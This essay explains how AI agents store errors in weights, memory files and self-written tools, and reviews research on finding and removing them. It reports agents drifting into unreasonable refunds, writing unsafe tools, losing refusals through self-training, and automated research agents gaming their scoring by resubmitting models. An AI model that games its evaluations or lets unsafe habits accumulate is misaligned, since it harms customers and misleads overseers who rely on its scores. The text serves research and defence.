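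Dehaene and Naccache's commentary is not a completely independent test. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the company invited it and that the two helped develop the theory that inspired the work. Anthropic's researchers also changed their report partly in response to the pair's questions. This may have improved the paper, but other groups still need to repeat the main results. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. It also notes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

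### From a workspace to a veto

As with the brain, finding a workspace in a model would not settle whether the model has a central decider, because the contents of the workspace could compete for influence on the answer without any process choosing between them.

To show that a model has a central decider, researchers would need to find a component that receives candidate answers on many subjects and can block any of them, with no other component able to override it. Disabling this component should let through answers it would normally block, while leaving the model able to represent both the right and wrong answers. If disabling it also damaged those representations, the researchers might only have removed something the model needs to process the question at all.

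Every word a language model writes passes through one final step. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a simple rule uses these probabilities to pick one, for instance the most probable. The rule doesn't judge whether the text it picks is true.

Once the model writes a claim, that claim becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next word. The model can add "Wait, that's wrong", but in ordinary generation it can't go back and delete the claim. Its written corrections are therefore more like the court that reviews laws already in force than a decider that approves each claim in advance. An earlier process might still have kept the model from writing other claims.

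### Can a model detect a change in its own activations?

A decider would also need some access to what the rest of the model is doing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested for such access by inserting the activation pattern for a known concept into a running model and asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Because the experimenter knows which concept was inserted, a correct report is better evidence of introspection than a model's unprompted description of its thoughts.

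The models sometimes noticed the concept and named it. An online summary with the same title, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports that the strongest model succeeded in about 20% of trials. In a follow-up on open models, Macar and colleagues also found modest detection rates, but no false alarms. Models that had only learned to predict text lacked the ability, which appeared during the later training that turns them into assistants. A detection is therefore worth taking seriously, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that nothing is there.

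Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open models and found that the models could often detect that something had changed but could not reliably identify what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete concepts. This resembles noticing an error without being able to locate it. Such limited information might be enough to prompt a pause or a recheck, but not to identify which part of an answer to reject.

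Lindsey's abstract, which Thomas (2025) reposted, also reports that some models can use their memory of earlier intentions to distinguish their own output from text someone else inserted in it. This could affect experiments like Tsui's, because a model that can tell it didn't write an inserted error may respond to it differently than to an error of its own.

In one respect, an inserted concept is also easier to detect than a learned error would be. It disturbs the activations the model would otherwise have produced, so a process that compares them with normal activations could detect the difference. A learned error comes from the model's own weights. If training has wrongly taught a model that the last train leaves at 11:40, the activations behind that answer may be as normal as those behind a correct one.

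## How artificial agents store mistakes, and ways to find and remove them

Suppose a travel company uses an AI agent, a language model that can also run tools and keep notes. The agent tells customers that the last train leaves at 11:40, but it actually leaves at 11:20. The mistake could be stored in the model's weights from training, in a memory file that the agent wrote and reads before each task, or in a timetable program that the agent wrote.

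An engineer can open the memory file or the program, find the wrong time for the last train and change it. The error is harder to find in the weights, which are billions of numbers with no labels to show which ones store that time. The memory file, program and weights can all change as the agent works. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents with an update rule much like the one for a self-modifying mind, except that it also takes in feedback on each task.

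### Errors in the weights

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight language models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each country. The models then preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

To find out whether the models would also use the false facts, the researchers had them play a game:

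1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one.
2. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities.
3. The program picks the city whose correct set of answers is closest to the ones the model gave.

The answers for any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer can't change the result. The program picked the false capital in 2.7% to 21.3% of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after equivalent training on true statements. These figures understate the effect of the false facts, because the program also picked the true capital less often, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. For the model Gemma-2-9B, false capitals rose by 10.3 points while correct picks fell by 26.4, so most of the new errors were other cities. If some of a model's answers fit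 Paris and others fit Berlin, together they may fit Madrid just as well. An engineer who saw Madrid would have little reason to suspect a false belief about Berlin.

Errors can also enter the weights when a model trains on its own work. Shao and colleagues ran a method called Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. They trained two models for 200 steps and tested their responses to harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses tended to fall as training went on, and this could happen even when the models' self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

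To address errors learned from false text, *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training models on false claims that are explicitly labeled as false and paired with corrections. This works only if the model learns the label along with the claim.

Tian and Rizoiu tested a related remedy, correcting the text itself. They used Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action of various kinds against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit deliberately. After a model was trained on the misleading posts, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires stated that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. When the posts gave the correct figure of 24 but kept the misleading wording about arrests,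 the model still learned the story.

### Errors in written memory

Agents often store records of earlier tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that looked up the most similar past tasks before starting a new one. One answered questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on computer networks. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including any mistakes in it.

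The researchers compared four rules for what to store. The table gives each agent's success rate.

| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that passed a comparison with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

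Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong when it copies from a correct record and 60% wrong when it copies from a faulty one. If a share *m* of its records is faulty, its error rate is

0.1 + 0.5*m*.

If the agent stores all its work, the faulty share of its memory, *m*, moves towards its error rate. The two are equal at 0.2, which is twice the error rate the agent would have with a perfect memory. A filter that rejects 80% of the faulty work and none of the correct work would hold the error rate at about 11%.

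An agent can learn a mistake from a single misleading success. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that saved its past conversations and the ratings it received. Its behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60, its safety score had fallen sharply. In another experiment, a coding agent summarised useful strategies from its own work over three rounds. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% without these notes to 54.4% with them.

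An error can outlast the note that contains it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a process they call *error reproduction*:

1. The agent stores a faulty rule.
2. It follows the rule, and stores records of what it did.
3. Someone deletes the rule.
4. The agent looks through its records for lessons and writes the same rule again.

Wang and colleagues found associations between agents' earlier and later rules. This is consistent with error reproduction, but the rules could also be similar because the agents derived them from the same tasks.

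### Errors in the agent's own code

Agents that write their own tools can store mistakes in those tools too. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first was a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive file, that might lead the agent to write a tool. The second called for the same tool in a riskier setting, for instance on an archive built to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time.

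The tool was flawed in only about half of these cases. On average, agents reused a flawed tool in 34.5% of the tests. In another 31%, the agent used a sound tool but left out a safety check. Repairing every tool would therefore have left nearly half of the failures. In a separate example, an agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The program left in ages and postcodes, which could identify patients. HACKER could misuse a stored procedure in the same way.

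Sometimes an agent behaves badly even though no single piece of its code looks wrong. Shao and colleagues let a system improve its own procedure for coding tasks, and the resulting procedure was to write three solutions and combine them. The system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to select the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one.

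### Testing from outside

Asking a model about a fact can miss a stored error, as the capital-city game shows. In a version with 500 false statements per country, two small models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so they would have passed a test on those capitals. Yet these cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which one model's pick changed from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 for the other model. Between two truthfully trained models, such changes occurred in only about 3 and 1.5 games.

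The direct question didn't reveal the error because it showed only which capital the model preferred. Training had removed most of the smaller model's large preference for the true capital, but the model still slightly preferred it. Tests should therefore also include tasks that use the fact, much as a teacher would test the girl's subtraction in a shop as well as in the classroom.

Comparing the agent with an earlier version can reveal errors that nobody thought to ask about. But any training changes some of a model's choices, so the comparison needs a baseline. Tian and Rizoiu trained two models, A and B, on true statements, and a third, P, on false ones. If *T*(A, P) is the share of games in which a given change occurs between A and P, then the part due to the false statements is estimated by

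*T*(A, P) − ½[*T*(A, B) + *T*(B, A)].

Suppose 12% of picks change from right to wrong from A to P, 5% from A to B, and 7% from B to A. The average between the truthful models, A and B, is 6%, so only the other 6 percentage points count as evidence against the false training.

Earlier versions also help to show when an error arose. Shao and colleagues traced the refund agent's collapse to a particular exchange because they had tested the agent every ten rounds. Testing it only at the start and after 100 rounds would have left them many more conversations to search.

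### Asking the model about itself

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models could describe behaviours they had learned in training, without being trained to describe themselves. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments with a much smaller change to each model. They trained one model to choose risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to manipulate people into saying a particular word. When the models were asked about themselves, the first described itself as risk-seeking every time, and the second described its code as insecure in 85% of its answers. The third identified its target word in 66% of answers for one word and 56% for another.

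*Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models can learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data can. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too, as they should if the model had some access to its own dispositions.

Self-report has two weaknesses as a way to find errors. The examiner has to know what to ask, and Bozoukov and colleagues asked about exactly the behaviour they had trained. More importantly, a model that can describe a habit may not identify it as a mistake. If a model has learned a false fact, an honest report will include it.

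Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on thousands of invented articles and textbook passages that treated a false claim as true, for instance that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then told each model that it had just learned something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. Most of the plausible false beliefs survived, and many also survived a four-turn debate with another model. Obviously false beliefs survived less often. One model solved physics problems as if gravity followed an inverse cube law, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Asking a model to criticise a text can therefore uncover some errors that asking it to answer questions does not, but mostly errors that conflict with much other knowledge.

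### Looking for the change inside the model

Researchers can also look for errors without relying on what the model writes. Bozoukov and colleagues left the original weights *W* alone and added a small trainable part, so that one layer turned an input *x* into

*Wx* + *cBAx*,

where *c* is a fixed scaling factor. In the simplest case, *A* reduces the input to a single number and *B* is a fixed list of numbers. Training can then only push the layer's output along one direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

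The researchers compared the activations of the trained and original models and extracted the main direction in which they differed. Adding this direction to the original model reproduced most of the trained behaviour. The model then described itself as risk-seeking in 100% of answers, the same as after training, and as a writer of insecure code in 76%, compared with 85% after training. A direction taken from the wrong task did much worse, at 10% to 22%.

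This is a compact description of what training changed, but it came from an easy case. The researchers had the earlier version and knew they had trained in one narrow behaviour, whereas ordinary training changes many things at once. The directions for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, so finding one would not have helped find the other.

When no earlier version exists, researchers can use a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the activations they produce in the model. In a post about experiments by Slocum and colleagues, Anthropic explains that if a probe classifies an implanted claim as false, the model may still represent the truth somewhere, even if its answers don't show it. The probes could identify many implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge. They had much more trouble with plausible ones, which are also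 the errors people are most likely to overlook.

### Retraining

The usual way to correct an error found in the weights is more training. Tian and Rizoiu report that training on true statements restored the models' correct answers about capitals but not the decisions that depended on them. Similarly, the retraction about the warehouse fire corrected the claim but left some of the conclusions drawn from it in place.

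Retraining can also damage unrelated knowledge. After learning false capitals, one model scored 4.39 points lower on a broad multiple-choice test. But it scored only 0.31 points lower than a copy given the same training with true capitals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the loss therefore came from the extra training, not the falsehoods, so an engineer who retrains a model to correct it risks a similar loss. Retraining also doesn't always work. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model some further safety training, its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

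The best results come from a search through many methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this search to AI agents. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct one kind of bad behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs, in a small open model. The agent proposed a method, described it in writing before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

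For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has achieved a share of 0.5 of the possible improvement. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, so a method could not do well by fixing the behaviour on some tests and leaving it unchanged on another. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.60 but a geometric mean of only 0.20.

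For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved performance on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the gains also appeared in simulated conversations of up to five turns, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents had only one test to improve, the result did not generalise. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly weakened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, though a method could have harmed abilities that nobody measured. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

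These varied tests make it less likely that the training only taught the models to recognise when they were being tested. They don't show that the bad behaviour is gone, because Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement lasts after extensive training on other tasks, a check like testing an extinguished fear in a new place. The project also depended on having good tests for each behaviour.

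In an early trial on a much stronger model, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 training examples. The corrected model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had used the same audit to choose its examples, so the 65% score is probably inflated.

### Editing one fact, or removing it

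To avoid retraining a model over one wrong fact, some methods locate the weights that link a subject to a fact and adjust them, for example to change the baking temperature linked to "cake" from 350°F to 450°F. Slocum and colleagues tested one of the best of these methods, AlphaEdit, on 24 false claims. It often changed one statement or consequence without changing related ones, and the model abandoned the new beliefs when challenged. Training on invented documents worked much better, partly because the documents were varied and discussed each claim's background and implications.

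These experiments replaced truths with falsehoods, whereas an engineer would want to do the reverse, so the results may not carry over exactly. But they suggest that if she edits only the departure time, the travel agent may say that the last train leaves at 11:20 and still tell customers that it arrives at 12:10. She would do better to train it on many texts that include both the right time and what follows from it, such as connections, arrival times and taxi bookings.

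*Unlearning* aims to remove knowledge without replacing it. One simple method reverses ordinary training, adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. But a model may stop giving a train's departure time as "11:40" either because it has lost the information or because it has only learned not to express it. Evaluators therefore try to extract the information with adversarial prompts, and they can also use the relearning test from research on memory. Suppose a model has unlearned 100 train departure times that follow no pattern. An engineer teaches it 20 of them again and asks about the other 80. If it now gets 60 of those right, the information must still have been in the weights, because the 20 could not have supplied it.

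### Deleting memories

Written memories are easier to remove, if someone knows which ones to delete. Xiong and colleagues used a simple form of credit assignment to decide. Each time the agent consulted a record, an evaluator scored the work that followed. Once the agent had used a record more than a set number of times, the system deleted it if its average score was too low. This minimum gives a good record some protection against being deleted after an unlucky start, the mistake behind the hot stove effect.

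The results depended on the evaluator. When it compared each result with the known answer, deletion raised the success rate from 38.9% to 42.7% for hospital records, from 50.9% to 51.8% for driving, and from 63.3% to 67.7% for network attacks. When the evaluator was a language model without special knowledge of the task, deletion made the driving agent slightly worse and lowered the network agent's success rate from 60.7% to 53.1%. The language model had probably misjudged some good records and deleted them.

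An engineer can warn the agent about its records instead of deleting them. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The warning worked like a partial veto because it left the notes unchanged, and they continued to influence the agent.

Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the records but not the rules. Their agent stores what happened in each task, works out advice when it needs some, and then discards the advice. This design beat three other kinds of memory in eight of nine combinations of model and task. A mistaken rule no longer stays in memory for the agent to retrieve directly, but the agent can still reproduce errors because bad advice can affect what it does and therefore what it records.

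What a model learned in training can also weaken the effect of a false statement in the text it reads. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt. Several turns of objections weakened their belief in these facts more than they weakened beliefs instilled by training on documents. A customer might therefore persuade the travel agent that a note is wrong, but if the note stays in the file, the next customer will have to persuade it again.

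### Undoing changes that don't pay

All of these remedies require someone to identify the error first. An agent could instead undo any change that has not been followed by better results. Schmidhuber's *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* describes an agent that changes its own procedures and can reverse any of those changes throughout its life. It keeps a change only if it has received reward faster since making the change than before.

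Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward up to time *t*, and let *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on be the times of the changes still in force, starting with the oldest. At each check, Schmidhuber (2017) requires that

*R*(*t*)/*t* < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*v*₁)]/(*t* − *v*₁) < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*v*₂)]/(*t* − *v*₂) < …

The average reward since each change must be higher than the average since the change before it, and the average since the first change must be higher than the average over the agent's whole life. If the latest change fails this test, the agent undoes it and tests the change before it.

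Suppose an agent has earned 20 units of reward by step 100, when it changes one of its procedures, and 30 units by step 200. Over its whole life, it has averaged 30/200 = 0.15 units per step. Since the change, it has earned 10 units in 100 steps, or 0.10 per step. Because 0.10 is less than 0.15, the agent undoes the change. It would have kept the change only if it had earned more than 20 units in the second hundred steps, and so earned faster than before.

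When there are several changes, it is not enough for the agent to improve on its original performance. Suppose another agent makes changes at steps 100 and 200, and its total reward is 20 by step 100, 50 by step 200 and 75 by step 300.

| Period | Reward | Steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 75 | 300 | 0.250 |
| Since the first change | 55 | 200 | 0.275 |
| Since the second change | 25 | 100 | 0.250 |

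The agent earned 0.20 per step before either change, 0.30 after the first and 0.25 after the second. It kept the first change and undid the second, which had lowered its earnings per step, even though 0.25 is still above the original 0.20.

This method solves part of the credit assignment problem without a judge that understands the changes. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering point out in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* that it can also credit a change that helps mainly by preparing for later ones, because each check counts all the reward up to the present.

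But the rule measures only what happened after a change, which the change may not have caused. If tasks become harder at step 100, the agent may undo a useful change, and if they become easier, it may keep a harmful one. When it makes several changes between two checkpoints, it keeps or reverses them together. According to *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, the procedures under review also help determine when the checks happen, so a harmful change might delay the check that would remove it.

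### Keeping the earlier versions

The *Gödel machine*, another of Schmidhuber's ideas, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the new version was better. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, replaced proof with testing (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). It keeps an archive of the agents it has produced (*Darwin Godel Machine*, 2025). In each round it selects some of them as parents, and each parent produces a modified version of itself.

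The success-story algorithm makes a single line of changes and undoes those that fail. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps many lines, so a bad change in one doesn't affect the others. It can also return to an agent that seemed unpromising and develop it in another direction. But if the tests miss a flaw, every descendant of the flawed agent can inherit it. If that agent produces three others, and each of those produces three more, the archive could contain 13 agents with the same error, and their agreement wouldn't be evidence that they were right.

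*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. Like Schmidhuber's long-term accounting, this method can credit a change that does little by itself for what it makes possible.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, so an agent that damages its own code can't also damage the process that selects among agents. Other systems, including Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This could help them learn better ways to improve, but it could also introduce errors into the part that is supposed to correct errors.

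### What each view of the mind recommends

Someone who thinks the mind has an executive would add a checker to the travel agent and give the checker information the agent had not used. The railway's official timetable would be a good source, but a second copy of the same model may have learned the same wrong time. The experiments on agent memory support this advice, since comparing records with known answers worked better than having a language model judge them, both for storing records and for deleting them.

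A checker that only blocks answers is not enough on its own. If it catches 98% of the agent's false statements about the last train, about 20 in every 1,000 customers who ask will still hear the wrong time. A checker also can't have independent information about everything. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do research that is hard to supervise, their work may contain systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. People would then trust a wrong result because it had passed inspection.

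On the self-modifying view, the agent will keep changing, so its designers should record each change, test it and keep the means to reverse it. They could then remove the stored error as well as block its effects. This approach fails if the test rewards the error. Suppose the customer-service agent received 60 high ratings in 100 conversations before it learned to give unreasonable refunds, and 90 in the next 100. Its average is 0.75 over all 200 conversations and 0.90 since the change, so the success-story algorithm would keep the change. The designers would have an accurate record of the error, but neither the record nor the ratings would show that the company was losing money. A system can also learn to pass its error check without removing the error.

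The two recommendations work better together. If the travel agent keeps its facts in written memory, its designers could proceed as follows:

1. Record where each fact came from and what the agent has concluded from it.
2. Compare the facts regularly with a source the agent didn't use, such as the official timetable.
3. When a fact turns out to be wrong, withdraw it along with any conclusions that have no other support, as a truth maintenance system does.
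4. Test the agent on tasks that use the fact indirectly, such as booking a taxi to meet the train.
5. If it has become worse at something else, restore the earlier version and try a different correction.

The same plan would work for a program if the agent records which other tools rely on it. The plan is much harder to follow for a model's weights, because training leaves no list of the conclusions the model has drawn from each fact. The designers could go back to a copy saved before the error appeared, if they know when that was, but they would lose everything else the model had learned since.
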